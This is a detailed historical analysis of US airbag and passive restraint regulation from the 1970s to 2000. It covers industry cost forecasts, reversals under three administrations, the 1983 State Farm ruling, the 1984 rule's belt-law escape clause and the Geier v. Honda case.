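Other estimates suggest that the percentage saved is not constant. Suppliers told Congress in 1979 that a driver's airbag unit would cost 62 percent less at 100,000 a year than at 13,000, but only 75 percent less at 900,000. In its 1984 analysis, NHTSA estimated that a full front system would cost about $1,500 at 10,000 cars a year, $600 at 100,000, $340 at 300,000 and $320 at a million. On those figures, nearly all the savings come by 300,000 cars a year.

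This is a problem for the companies' forecasts, because most of their "low" volumes were already above that level. Going from 400,000 cars to 3.5 million should cut the cost by about 36 percent on Abeles's curve, and by much less on NHTSA's figures. General Motors' forecast fell by 67 percent, so volume can account for only about half of the drop, and probably less. Ford's price dropped from $575 at 787,000 cars to $235 at nearly all its cars, although at its 1982 sales that would have less than doubled production. Some of Ford's drop is inflation, since the $575 figure is in 1982 prices.

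### Write-offs and markups

Part of the rest came from how the companies charged for tools and development. Suppose a company spends $200 million on plants and tools, the sum General Motors mentioned in 1973. Recovering it all from 400,000 airbag cars built in a single year would add $500 to each car, while spreading it over five years at 3.5 million cars a year would add about $11.

*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004), a version of the research for California's air pollution regulator, says that the industry sometimes overestimated costs on purpose, by assuming low volumes and unusual write-off schedules. DeLorean had similarly charged that General Motors departed from its usual accounting because it opposed the rule. He knew the company's methods, but that doesn't prove a motive, since a company that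 really intends to sell few airbags also has to recover its costs from few cars.

Markup was the other large item. In July 1979 A. C. Malliaris, who ran NHTSA's office of vehicle safety standards, wrote an internal memo with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs". It compared each system's cost to the manufacturer with its price to the buyer. General Motors' $581 system would cost the company $221, and Ford's $575 system would cost it $213. Across the limited-volume forecasts, the price was 2.6 to 2.8 times the cost. The memo became public through Ditlow's group.

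NHTSA used a much smaller multiple. It multiplied the cost of parts and labor by 1.33 to get the dealer's price, then by about 1.14 to get the buyer's price, for a combined multiple of 1.51. (Abeles's main text gives about 2, but that figure counts the first step twice. The appendix gives 1.51, as NHTSA does.) With NHTSA's multiple, General Motors' $221 would become a price of about $334, over 40 percent less than the $581 forecast for the same airbag.

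Ford gave NHTSA a reasonable reply in 1983. It said that it divided its fixed costs by the number of cars it planned to build, rather than using a standard markup. Fixed costs and profit added 46 percent to the variable cost at 200,000 cars and 29 percent at 800,000. Ford's dealer margin was high because it planned to put airbags on large cars, where dealers earn more. NHTSA conceded that an average markup is wrong for small volumes. But Ford's percentages, with its dealer margin of 22 percent, produce a multiple of only about 1.8 at 200,000 cars, well below the 2.75 in the memo. The most likely reason is that the memo's cost figures left out some things that Ford counted as variable costs, such as changes to the car itself. If so, the memo overstated the markups.

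By the end of 1983, the dispute had shifted to the cost of the parts. General Motors told NHTSA that full front airbags would cost $838 even at 3 million cars a year. That was more than four times its 1979 forecast for nearly full installation, though general inflation since then had been under 40 percent. The company's price was now about 1.6 times its variable cost, close to NHTSA's multiple, but it estimated the passenger unit at $218, compared with NHTSA's $85, and the driver's unit at $118, compared with NHTSA's $39.

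NHTSA got its figures from teardown studies, in which engineers take a product apart, price every piece and add standard markups. Its contractors had done this with a Ford system and a Mercedes-Benz system. When they repriced the Ford system for 1982, the largest change was in the price of the microprocessor, which fell from $35 for a military-grade chip to $4.40 for an automotive one. Ford still wanted the military-grade chip because it was reluctant to use a less reliable part in something that had to work the first time. NHTSA estimated that this choice alone added about $60 to the system's price.

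### What airbags turned out to cost

Later teardown studies show whose cost forecasts were closer. Abeles collects their results and converts them to 2002 dollars. The results are estimates rather than actual sale prices, and they use NHTSA's markup, which favors the agency.

NHTSA estimated the cost of the driver's airbag alone very accurately. Its 1984 estimate of $220 is about $390 in 2002 dollars, and a 1988 teardown of a Ford Tempo also put the cost at $390, at 350,000 cars a year. General Motors had forecast about $870 in the same dollars, at 3 million cars. The two sides still held to their positions in July 1992, when *Motor Vehicle Regulations* (1992), a report to Congress on how agencies estimate such costs, gave NHTSA's figure as $220 and the industry's as about $500.

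The companies' forecasts look more accurate for airbags in both front seats, if one uses their 1979 figures for full-volume production. Systems in a 1992 Ford Crown Victoria, a 1998 Chrysler and a 2000 Ford Taurus cost between $330 and $400 in 2002 dollars, excluding the seat belts. Abeles converts the 1979 forecasts to 2002 dollars as $344 for General Motors, $419 for Ford and $200 for NHTSA. That conversion treats the forecasts as 1982 prices. If they were in 1979 prices, each should be about a third higher, or roughly $460, $560 and $270. On either reading, NHTSA's forecast was too low. General Motors' was between correct and 40 percent too high, and Ford's was further off but still much closer than its $828 figure would suggest.

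Only the forecasts for limited production proved too high, and those were the ones the companies had called realistic. General Motors forecast $581 per car at 400,000 cars a year, which is at least $1,036 in 2002 dollars. The 1988 study priced two airbags and automatic belts in a Tempo at $466 per car for production of 350,000 cars. Using General Motors' much larger markup instead of NHTSA's would raise that to about $800, still well below the forecast.

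Some of the difference came from better technology, which the companies could not have counted on in 1979. Most systems in 1990 used three or four electromechanical crash sensors, but by 1998 half used a single electronic one. A representative of Takata, one of the largest airbag suppliers, told Abeles that the cost of producing the bag, inflator and cover fell from more than $200 in the late 1980s to less than $50 fifteen years later. He credited better inflators and the large increase in production.

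## Reversals under three presidents and the Supreme Court ruling of 1983

The prices that Ford and General Motors forecast in 1979 were for a passive restraint rule that never took effect. William Coleman, Transportation Secretary under President Gerald Ford, decided in 1976 not to require passive restraints. Brock Adams required them in 1977 under Jimmy Carter, and the Reagan administration withdrew the requirement in 1981. All three administrations accepted that airbags worked, but they disagreed about what the public would tolerate and, by 1981, about what carmakers would install.

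### Coleman's demonstration fleet

James Gregory, the head of NHTSA, recommended a mandate in April 1976, shortly before he left the agency, that would require passive protection for drivers in 1980 models and for front passengers two years later. He called the shortage of field data the plan's "Achilles heel", because airbags had gone off only 89 times on the road, but he thought the evidence was good enough to proceed.

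Coleman, a corporate lawyer, took charge of the question himself. According to Albaum, Coleman gave the work to a task force outside NHTSA, and its leader came from Coleman's old law firm and was new to the subject. In June the Department of Transportation (1976) announced a hearing for August and proposed keeping the existing rules for another year. Coleman announced his decision on December 6, a month after President Ford lost the election.

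He accepted that airbags worked, that they could cost about $100 a car, and that passive restraints would prevent some 12,000 deaths a year. But he believed most Americans would reject them. If Congress then cancelled the rule, as it had cancelled the interlock, he thought the industry would have wasted $600 million and the public would trust safety regulation less.

Surveys only partly supported him. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that about 80 percent of people planning to buy a new car preferred protection that required no action from them. In the carmakers' own poll, drivers were less likely to vote against an airbag law than against a seat belt law. But when General Motors telephoned 475 recent Oldsmobile buyers in 1975, only 1 percent said they would be greatly interested in airbags at $300, compared with about a third at $100.

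Coleman therefore proposed to sell 500,000 cars with cheap airbags over two years and use the results to persuade the rest of the public. At least half the cars would have airbags for both driver and passenger, at no more than $100, and the others would have a driver's airbag for $50. Buyers would pay $36 million of the $86 million cost, and the industry would pay most or all of the remainder. George Eads, an official at the White House's Council on Wage and Price Stability, had suggested a test of this size in 1975 to gather data, and Ford and Chrysler had backed a large field test that year.

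Four carmakers reached agreements with the department, which announced them on January 18, 1977, two days before the administration ended:

| Company | What it agreed to | Price and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| General Motors | Capacity to build 300,000 cars with airbags in model years 1980 and 1981, up to 50,000 of them with a driver's airbag only | Coleman's price limits, and $5 million to $15 million for promotion |
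| Ford | 140,000 cars with a driver's airbag in the same years | $50 in 1976 dollars and $2 million for promotion, if Ford could get suitable liability insurance |
| Mercedes-Benz | 750 cars with a driver's airbag in model year 1980 and 1,500 in 1981 | No more than $425 |
| Volkswagen | At least 125,000 cars with automatic belts between 1975 and 1980 | Its existing pricing policy |

Allstate, Nationwide and Volkswagen's insurance company promised 30 percent off some injury coverage for cars with full front airbags.

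The airbag commitments add up to about 442,000 cars, more than forty times as many airbag cars as General Motors had sold. But General Motors had promised only the capacity to build its share, and Volkswagen's total included cars it had already sold. The agreements would also end if the department proposed a new passive restraint rule. The companies insisted on this clause, reasonably, since a company that has to equip every car doesn't need a demonstration. But a new administration was about to take office, so the clause meant they had committed to very little. The companies also gained an argument against a mandate, and at hearings that April nearly all the carmakers asked for a return to Coleman's plan.

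### Adams's rule and its long lead time

Adams, a former congressman, proposed a new rule in March 1977 and told reporters that the demonstration was "now out the window". He doubted that the law allowed a secretary to reject a safety standard because consumers might resist it. He also thought the reaction to the interlock was a poor guide to how people would react to a device they didn't have to operate. The demonstration would delay a decision for five to eight years, just as new fuel economy rules were making cars smaller and more dangerous in a crash.

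Adams sent the final rule to Congress on June 30, 1977. It required passive restraints in large cars from the 1982 model year, in mid-size cars from 1983 and in all cars from 1984. Companies could use airbags or automatic belts. The department expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, although Ralph Nader had warned at the April hearings that carmakers might collude to comply by using belts.

This schedule gave the companies about 50 months for large cars and 74 months for the smallest. In 1975, General Motors had told NHTSA that it would need 48 months to put airbags in all its cars, and Ford had said 52. The extra time was partly justified because small cars needed more development work and companies were having to redesign their models for fuel economy. Edward Cole, the former president of General Motors, also asked for six years. In January he had written that only a mandate would get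 passive restraints going and that "another test will prove nothing". Before he testified, he told Joan Claybrook, soon to be the head of NHTSA, that "the boys were really pressuring me".

Under the 1974 law, Congress could block the rule if both houses voted to do so. A House committee shelved a resolution of disapproval. The full Senate did the same by 65 votes to 31, according to the federal appeals court's decision in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (D.C. Circuit, 1982).

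Both sides then sued. In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation*, decided by 1979, the foundation challenged the mandate itself, while Nader argued that Adams had no good reason to delay it and phase it in. Judge Skelly Wright compared the two challengers to Scylla and Charybdis and upheld the rule. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In *Did Safer Really Have to Be Later for Big Cars?*, Nader complained of the opinion's "shallow cavalier quality".

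Nader lost the legal argument, but the lead time did prove to be the rule's weakness. No car had to comply until September 1981, more than seven months after Carter left office. In the meantime, the Iranian revolution pushed up fuel prices, Chrysler needed a federal rescue, and sales of new American cars fell 21 percent in 1980. Ford had said in 1975 that it could put airbags in a first line of cars in 33 months. On that schedule, some cars with airbags would have been on sale before the 1980 election.

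The delay also gave Congress time to reconsider. Riders to its spending bills for 1979 and 1980 barred the department from enforcing the rule in those years, when the rule did not yet apply. In December 1979 the House voted 320 to 73 to let buyers choose ordinary belts instead.

In 1980 negotiators from the two houses replaced that provision with one much more favorable to airbags. It would have required General Motors, Ford, Toyota, Nissan and Volkswagen each to offer airbags on at least one line of cars in three of the next four model years. One of the sponsors told the House that General Motors and Ford had said they could accept the bill. The Senate approved it. The House voted for it by 209 to 192, short of the two-thirds needed under the procedure being used. In December a motion to let it pass by a simple majority failed by 165 to 168. If two members had changed sides, the motion would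 have passed, which could have opened the way for the first law requiring companies to offer airbags.

### How automatic belts became detachable

Adams's rule depended on automatic belts protecting people about as well as airbags did, but a belt that owners could unhook and leave unhooked might not. NHTSA had seen this problem in 1971, when it proposed that automatic belts have an emergency release that would not separate the belt. For example, a lever might let the webbing run out so that a person could climb free.

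In April 1974, at a manufacturer's request, NHTSA allowed an ordinary latch as long as the car also had an ignition interlock and a buzzer to make people fasten the belt again. Congress banned both requirements that October. Within days, NHTSA removed the interlock and buzzer from the rule but kept the latch, although it could have gone back to its 1971 design. The ban therefore weakened the passive restraint rule too, but hardly anyone would have noticed, because no passive restraint requirement was in force at the time.

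In 1978, after Adams had issued his rule, General Motors told NHTSA that people disconnecting their belts would now be a major concern, and asked to use a spool that let out slack without detaching the belt. NHTSA agreed. The request counts against the view that the company always meant to defeat the rule with useless belts. By 1981, however, General Motors and Chrysler had told the agency they would use detachable belts. Three other companies expected to, five predicted that the industry would, and six did not say.

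### The 1981 rescission

Andrew Lewis, Reagan's Transportation Secretary, reopened the rule in February 1981, citing unemployment and the carmakers' losses. On April 6 the White House announced a package of help for the industry. It included a one-year delay for large cars, whose deadline was less than five months away, and a proposal to drop the requirement altogether. The rescission followed on October 23, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's *Rescission of the Passive Restraints Standard* (1982), a teaching case. Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, announced it. (He was not the Judge Peck who wrote the 1972 decision on crash dummies.)

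NHTSA said it still considered airbag technology sound, but the carmakers had changed their plans. They now intended to put airbags in less than 1 percent of new cars and automatic belts in about 99 percent, and most of these belts would be detachable. The agency said that once someone detached such a belt, it worked like an ordinary one, and people did not wear ordinary belts.

The agency estimated national belt use at 11 percent and the cost of the rule at about $1 billion a year. It calculated that the benefits would justify the cost if belt use rose by 13 percentage points, to 24 percent. But it said it could not reliably predict a rise of even 5 points. It also feared that people would resent paying for belts that did nothing, and that this would turn them against later safety measures.

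The best evidence came from cars already on the road. In one set of data on Volkswagen Rabbits, 36 percent of people wore manual belts and 81 percent wore automatic ones. This can be projected onto the whole country in two ways:

- **By addition:** Automatic belts raised use by 45 points, which would take the national figure from 11 to 56 percent.
- **By multiplication:** They raised use about 2.3 times, which would take it from 11 to about 25 percent.

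Both results are above 24 percent, the lower one barely. NHTSA objected that Rabbit buyers were richer and better educated than average, that many had chosen the automatic belts, and above all that the cars had interlocks. The last objection is strong. General Motors had removed the interlock from its 1980 Chevettes, and NHTSA still estimated automatic belt use in them at about 70 percent, but the shoulder part of that belt did not detach.

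Nobody knew how people would use a fully detachable belt, and NHTSA was right to say so. It is less clear why that uncertainty should have counted only against the rule. NHTSA estimated that raising belt use from 11 to 60 percent would save 8,750 lives a year. If lives saved increase in proportion to belt use, even the 5-point rise that NHTSA declined to predict would save about 900 a year, and the 13-point rise about 2,300.

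The carmakers began to dismantle their passive restraint programs on October 23 and 24, more than six weeks before the rescission took legal effect. They had spent about 35 percent of the $550 million budgeted for equipment, so stopping saved them roughly $360 million. Stopping also made the rescission hard to undo. When a court asked a year later whether the companies could comply by September 1983, NHTSA reported their answer that September 1985 was the earliest practicable date.

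### What Nordhaus estimated

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, had filed an analysis with the agency in May 1981, while it was still considering whether to rescind the rule. Five large car insurers paid for it. *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints*, a chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarizes the results.

Nordhaus assumed that every car would eventually have automatic belts. Once they did, the rule would bring $3.6 billion in benefits a year and cost $1.2 billion, so rescinding it would cost society $2.4 billion a year. The discounted loss over all future years was $33 billion. These figures used data from NHTSA and the manufacturers that Nordhaus considered biased against the belts. With assumptions he thought more reasonable, the loss rose to $69 billion. He estimated that airbags in every car would produce a net gain of $47 billion, even at $425 each.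 That gain is comparable to the $33 billion figure for belts because it also relies on the manufacturers' cost estimates. If the estimates of lives saved were right, he wrote, rescission would be like repealing a law that halved the homicide rate.

Carmakers attacked the assumption about belt use. If people unhooked the belts, buyers would be paying for equipment that current belt wearers did not need and others did not use. On Nordhaus's lower figures, the benefits could fall by two-thirds before the costs exceeded them, but they would fall further than that if nearly everyone who disliked belts detached them.

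Insurers had an interest in the answer, but researchers they had not hired reached similar conclusions about belts. Arnould and Grabowski, in a study that the same chapter reviews, put the net benefit of automatic belts between $3.4 billion and $8.5 billion a year. Their estimates for airbags ranged from a gain of $6.6 billion to a loss of $4.9 billion, mainly because airbags cost much more. Graham, Henrion and Morgan found that the benefits of the rule would exceed its costs by 95 percent, but that a law requiring people to wear belts would do even better. The Office of Technology Assessment criticized almost all the studies for leaving out discomfort and inconvenience, which are probably why many people did not wear belts.

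### Who sued, and what the appeals court said

State Farm, a car insurer, and the National Association of Independent Insurers challenged the rescission. The carmakers' and importers' trade associations joined the case, as did Consumer Alert and the Pacific Legal Foundation, both of which had argued against the mandate. The United Auto Workers, whose members built the cars, filed a brief asking the court to overturn the rescission.

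In 1982 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the insurers. Judge Abner Mikva reasoned that Congress had come so close to endorsing the rule that NHTSA needed especially convincing reasons to drop it. The agency had shown only that belt use might not rise enough, and Mikva thought it needed some evidence that it would not. He also faulted the agency for ignoring airbags and belts that stayed attached, and suspected that concern for a struggling industry had distorted its analysis. The court gave NHTSA 30 days to propose a schedule for reconsidering. The government, the carmakers and Consumer Alert asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision.

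### The Supreme Court's test

In its ruling of June 24, 1983, the Supreme Court first had to decide how closely courts should review an agency's decision to rescind a rule. The carmakers argued that rescinding a rule was like never issuing one, a choice that courts rarely overturn. Justice Byron White (1983) rejected that argument in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The 1966 Act provided for the same court review whether the agency was "establishing, amending, or revoking" a standard. An agency that adopted a rule had judged that the rule served the law's purpose, so it had to explain why it had changed its mind.

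The test was whether the agency had acted in a way that was "arbitrary and capricious", a phrase from the general law on federal agencies. Under it, a court may not replace the agency's judgment with its own. It asks whether the agency looked at the relevant data and drew a rational connection between the facts and its choice. White listed the faults that would normally make a rule fail:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
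- It ignored an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation ran counter to the evidence.
- The explanation was too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

The agency also had to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time, and its lawyers could not supply better ones later.

White rejected Mikva's stricter standard, but NHTSA still lost under the ordinary test. He rejected the stricter standard because the votes and failed bills of 1974 to 1980 had never become a law requiring passive restraints, and other votes in Congress had gone against them.

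### Nine votes on airbags, five to four on belts

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags, an option that its statement explaining the rescission never discussed. The rule had allowed either airbags or detachable belts, and the agency now believed that the belts would not work. White wrote that this was at most a reason to stop accepting the belts, since it cast no doubt on airbags. He described the industry as having waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag, and reasoned that carmakers' decision to install an ineffective belt gave the agency no reason to give up on a device that worked.

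The carmakers objected that no agency can study every conceivable alternative. White agreed, but said the airbag was different because the existing rule approved it. The government's side also argued that airbags were difficult to fit in small cars and that the public might react badly. These might have been good reasons, but NHTSA had not given them in 1981, so the Court would not consider them.

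All nine justices also wanted NHTSA to explain why it had rejected belts with a spool release. The agency had treated these belts much like the interlock, even though they did not stop a car from starting and NHTSA itself had found in 1978 that people could get out of them easily.

The Court split five to four only on detachable belts. White conceded that an agency may withdraw a rule because it is seriously uncertain whether the rule will work, which was more than Mikva had allowed. But the agency has to explain how the evidence leads to that conclusion, and NHTSA had overlooked a difference between the two kinds of belt. A person has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore belts some of the time, and with automatic belts, laziness or forgetfulness would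 keep them belted. The majority required only that the agency address this point, and did not say that belt use would rise.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this issue, thought the agency's explanation was adequate, "while by no means a model". NHTSA had said that belt use would probably rise a little, but not enough to justify the cost. Rehnquist also openly connected the case to the election of a president from another party. He called a change of administration "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits, as long as it stayed within the limits set by Congress. A new administration could not refuse to enforce laws it disliked, he wrote, but Congress had never passed a law requiring passive restraints.

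White's opinion also lets an agency change its view of the public interest if it gives reasons. Coleman and Adams reached opposite decisions from much the same evidence, and each explained his reasoning. The Reagan administration lost because it had not considered the obvious alternative.

### What the ruling did not order

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering airbags or any other passive restraint. The agency could require airbags, require belts that stayed attached, keep the old rule, or withdraw it again with a better explanation. The justices set no date for cars to comply and said the agency had enough reason to suspend the requirement while it reconsidered.

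The insurers had therefore won a second hearing before the administration that had ruled against them in 1981. Fourteen years after the first notice, carmakers still did not have to install passive restraints. But the department could no longer drop the rule without publicly explaining why it would not require airbags, and it chose instead to issue a new rule in 1984. The Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court that this rule phased in passive restraints from September 1986.

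## The 1984 rule, its escape clause and the lawsuits it blocked

Elizabeth Dole, Reagan's second Transportation Secretary, announced the new rule on July 11, 1984. It restored the passive restraint requirement and again let carmakers choose between airbags and automatic belts. An escape clause would cancel the requirement if enough states made people wear seat belts.

The rule required more than carmakers had asked for. At hearings in late 1983, nearly all of them wanted the department to withdraw the requirement again and the states to pass seat belt laws. Ford proposed a compromise in which every company would put passive restraints in 5 percent of its cars for four years. It called the idea of automatic protection "illusory", because even an airbag works best with a belt, but it also told NHTSA that airbags could save lives. Albaum reports that Diane Steed, who ran the agency by then,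 has said Ford's support was important to the people making the decision.

The White House could still have stopped the rule. Christopher DeMuth, who reviewed regulations for the president's budget office, argued for deregulation and thought the Supreme Court would allow the government to rescind the requirement if it gave better reasons. The senior staff sided with Dole, and Reagan agreed. According to James Burnley, Dole's deputy, she wanted airbags on the road and thought the worst outcome would be a fleet of cars with automatic belts that were easy to disable.

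### The phase-in and the credit for airbags

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) required each carmaker to put passive restraints in 10 percent of the cars it built for the American market from September 1986, 25 percent from September 1987, 40 percent from September 1988 and all of them from September 1989, when the 1990 models began. The 1977 rule had started with large cars. Albaum thinks the department dropped that approach because extra time for small cars would have helped importers.

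Until the 1990 model year, a car that protected its driver with something other than a belt counted as one and a half cars toward the requirement. A company building a million cars in the first year could comply by fitting automatic belts to 100,000 of them or airbags to about 66,700.

This credit was too small to make airbags the cheaper choice. In its impact analysis, NHTSA estimated that automatic belts would add $40 to the price of a car at high volumes, compared with $320 for airbags in both front seats. For the company in the example, belts would add $4 million and airbags about $21 million. Combining a driver's airbag with an automatic belt for the passenger also earned the credit, but at roughly $240 a car, this would still add $16 million. A company that started with small numbers of airbags would pay much more for them.

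At Ford's request, the department later made the airbag option easier by letting a car with a driver's airbag and an ordinary passenger belt count as one complying car. It first allowed this only during the phase-in, then extended it until September 1993.

### Why Dole did not require airbags

The Supreme Court had faulted the department for never considering a rule that required airbags in every car. Dole considered such a rule but rejected it. *State of New York v. Elizabeth Dole*, a Department of Justice brief defending the 1984 rule, lists four reasons.

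Cost was one. Besides the $320, an airbag would add $44 in fuel over the life of the car, and replacing it after a crash would cost $800, so some owners might not replace it. Carmakers estimated that the original airbag would also cost about $800.

Dole also worried about public reaction. Some people feared that airbags would go off by accident, or that the sodium azide used to inflate them was dangerous. She believed the department could answer these fears, but thought doing so would be easier if people who disliked airbags could buy a car with automatic belts.

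The third reason was safety. Airbags gave little protection in rollovers and rear-end crashes, and engineers had done little work on fitting them to small cars, where a bag might injure an unrestrained child. The department said it could not promise that an airbag would never kill a child, though it expected airbags to do more good than harm even for people sitting too close to them.

Dole also thought that requiring one device could discourage work on better ones. General Motors, for example, was trying to protect people with padding and changes to the car's structure. Finally, she had some doubt about whether the law let her require a specific device.

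### How the escape clause worked

The requirement would lapse if, by April 1, 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed belt laws that met the department's conditions. Each law had to cover the driver and the passenger by the other front door, and excuse people only for medical reasons. It also had to set a fine of at least $25 and let courts reduce the damages awarded to an injured person who had not worn a belt. The state had to run an education program and evaluate the law. Qualifying laws in the 16 largest states would have been enough.

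Burnley told Albaum that Dole's advisers came up with the idea after months of gathering facts. Belt laws would start saving lives immediately for very little money, while passive restraints would spread only as people replaced their cars. The child-seat laws that 47 states had recently passed encouraged the advisers. Just before Dole announced the rule, New York also passed the first law requiring adults to wear belts.

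NHTSA's estimates of the lives each policy would save a year, compared with belt use of 12.5 percent, show what was at stake:

| Policy | Belt use assumed | Lives saved a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airbags in every car | 12.5% (lap belts) | 4,410–8,960 |
| Automatic belts in every car | 20% | 520–980 |
| Automatic belts in every car | 70% | 5,030–7,510 |
| Belt laws in every state | 40% | 2,830–3,590 |
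| Belt laws in every state | 70% | 5,920–7,510 |
| Belt laws for two-thirds of the population | 40% | 1,900–2,410 |
| Belt laws for two-thirds of the population | 70% | 3,970–5,030 |

At the midpoint of each range, laws that only just met the threshold would save about two-thirds as many lives as airbags in every car if 70 percent of people obeyed them, and about a third as many if 40 percent did. But the estimates for airbags and automatic belts apply only once every car on the road has them, which would have taken until well after 1990. The department therefore had a good argument for wanting belt laws quickly.

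The department had a weaker argument for letting state belt laws replace passive restraints, since its own estimates showed that an airbag combined with a lap and shoulder belt protected people best. It responded that having both belt laws and passive restraints would ignore consumers' resistance to passive restraints and give states less reason to pass the laws.

### Belt laws that did not count

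Insurers and consumer groups called the clause the "trapdoor". The carmakers set up Traffic Safety Now to lobby for state belt laws. In *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*, Nader wrote that GM's chairman, Roger Smith, was privately boasting that he would win over states with more than two-thirds of the population within a year. Nader was a committed opponent and the boast is secondhand, but the two-thirds threshold did give the companies a clear financial reason to campaign.

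Supporters of airbags wanted belt laws too, as long as the laws did not cancel the federal rule. They therefore lobbied for laws that broke at least one of the department's conditions. Since one flaw was enough, this was fairly easy:

- New York set a maximum fine of $50 but no minimum, and the governor said people could leave off a shoulder belt that was uncomfortable.
- New Jersey capped its fine at $20.
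- Illinois barred courts from reducing the damages of people who had not buckled up.
- Missouri set a $5 penalty, according to law-school notes on The Climate Change and Public Health Law Site.
- California added a "poison pill", which would revoke its law if the department counted it toward the two-thirds. A lawyer for State Farm, the insurer, says his firm introduced the idea.

Sixteen states had passed laws by November 1985. In September 1986, the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Elizabeth Dole* (1986) put the number at 20, with 60 percent of the population, and said that apparently none of the laws met the conditions. Because the remaining states had only 40 percent of the population, some of the 20 would have to tighten their laws even if every remaining state passed a qualifying one. Twenty-seven states had laws before Nebraska and Massachusetts repealed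 theirs late in 1986.

The department could have encouraged stricter laws by telling states whether their bills qualified, but it declined to. Burnley and Steed later said they wanted to let the process play out and get the benefits of both belt laws and automatic restraints. Burnley also said he and Dole were dismayed to see groups lobbying for deliberately deficient laws, because the conditions were meant to make the laws enforceable. Albaum finds no clear evidence of whether Dole hoped the clause would cancel her rule. Her efforts to encourage airbags suggest she did not, though the clause gave the carmakers what they had asked for, if they could get the laws passed.

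State Farm, other insurers and New York State had meanwhile asked the D.C. Circuit to strike out the clause. Judge Kenneth Starr held that the challenge was not ripe, meaning it had come too early for a court to decide. Ripeness depends on whether the issue is fit for a decision now and whether waiting would seriously hurt the challengers. Starr thought the department would probably never cancel the rule, and said the insurers could return to court if it was about to.

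The insurers had argued that the clause was already doing harm by discouraging states from passing tough belt laws. Lobbying by their own side was good evidence of this. Starr replied that any such harm fell on states that had not sued.

New York also argued that Dole should have required airbags, belts that stayed attached, or both. Starr ruled that she had considered each option and given adequate reasons for rejecting it. Judge Abner Mikva, who had written the 1982 opinion against the rescission, dissented in part. He thought the department had never seriously considered having both belt laws and passive restraints, and had dismissed the idea with a "one sentence indirect retort". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

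April 1, 1989, passed without enough qualifying laws, and the requirement took effect for all 1990 cars.

The carmakers had failed to cancel the rule, but their campaign helped to raise belt use. In NHTSA's surveys of 19 cities, belt use rose from 14 percent in 1983 to 39 percent in the first half of 1986 and 42 percent a year later. By rough arithmetic, belts prevented about 7 percent of the deaths in frontal crashes in 1983 and about 21 percent in 1987. No passive restraint rule could have done this so quickly, because most cars on the road in 1987 were built before the phase-in began.

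The belt laws might have done more with stronger enforcement. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that belt use jumped after a law passed and then declined. Use was higher where police enforced the law vigorously and could stop a driver just for being unbelted. Only 8 of the 25 states with laws at the end of 1986 allowed such stops.

### The belts most carmakers chose

Carmakers could not count on the escape clause to free them from the rule before the 1987 models, so they prepared to comply while they lobbied. Most chose automatic belts, which were cheap and needed less engineering than airbags, especially on the passenger's side.

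General Motors and Chrysler used detachable belts, while Ford, Toyota and Nissan used motorized belts that did not detach. In the Toyota Cressida, the first car with the system, the upper end of the belt ran along a track above the door. It slid forward when the door opened and back when the door closed, drawing the belt across the occupant's chest. The occupant still had to fasten a separate lap belt by hand.

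Ford studied the automatic belts in Volkswagen Rabbits and Toyota Cressidas and concluded that they were almost as effective as ordinary lap and shoulder belts. It chose motorized belts for its own cars, although they added $150 to the cost of each car and there were cheaper ways to comply.

The detachable belts did poorly, as many people had predicted. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that people were much less likely to use them than the motorized ones. General Motors had told NHTSA that once people disconnected automatic belts, use would fall close to the level for ordinary belts. It expected the same even of belts designed not to detach, so it had no reason to pay for a better belt when the rule accepted the detachable one.

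Dole had considered banning detachable belts but decided against it, because surveys suggested that 10 to 20 percent of people would cut a belt they could not unlatch, and because such belts would make the middle front seat hard to reach.

Buyers did not ask for automatic belts either. In a national survey NHTSA sponsored in early 1986, only 40 percent of people had heard of them, and most of those did not know how they worked. Sixty percent preferred ordinary belts. More than 90 percent had heard of airbags, and most liked them, though only a third would pay about what the department thought airbags cost.

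Insurers had fought for the rule, but they did little to reward the better devices. In 1987 the organization that filed rates for many of them gave a 30 percent discount for automatic belts of any kind but only 20 percent for a driver's airbag.

### Alexis Geier's Honda

In January 1992, Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree in Washington, D.C. She was seriously injured despite wearing her seat belt. The car had no airbag or automatic belt, which was legal because only 10 percent of Honda's 1987 cars had to have passive restraints. Geier and her parents sued Honda, claiming that the car was defectively designed because it had no driver's airbag.

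Other people injured in cars without airbags had brought similar suits. Carmakers argued that the 1966 Act's clause against differing state standards blocked these suits. The plaintiffs argued that the Act's clause on common-law liability preserved them all.

The Supreme Court ruled for Honda by five votes to four in May 2000. Justice Stephen Breyer wrote the majority opinion, and he summarized its reasoning in a later case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* (2011). The Court took three steps:

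1. The clause on state standards did not block the suits, because the clause on liability showed that Congress wanted some of them to go ahead.
2. The clause on liability did not protect a suit that actually conflicted with a federal rule. Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law that stands in the way of its purposes.
3. Geier's suit did conflict with the 1984 rule, because the department had deliberately sought a mix of devices. If juries could punish Honda for not installing airbags, Honda would no longer have a choice.

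For the third step, Breyer relied on the explanation the department had published with the rule. The department had started with only 10 percent of cars so that companies could improve airbags and look for alternatives. It hoped to learn which devices worked best, and feared that requiring airbags in every car would provoke a backlash like the one against the ignition interlock. Breyer also gave weight to the government's 1999 view that the suit would frustrate these aims.

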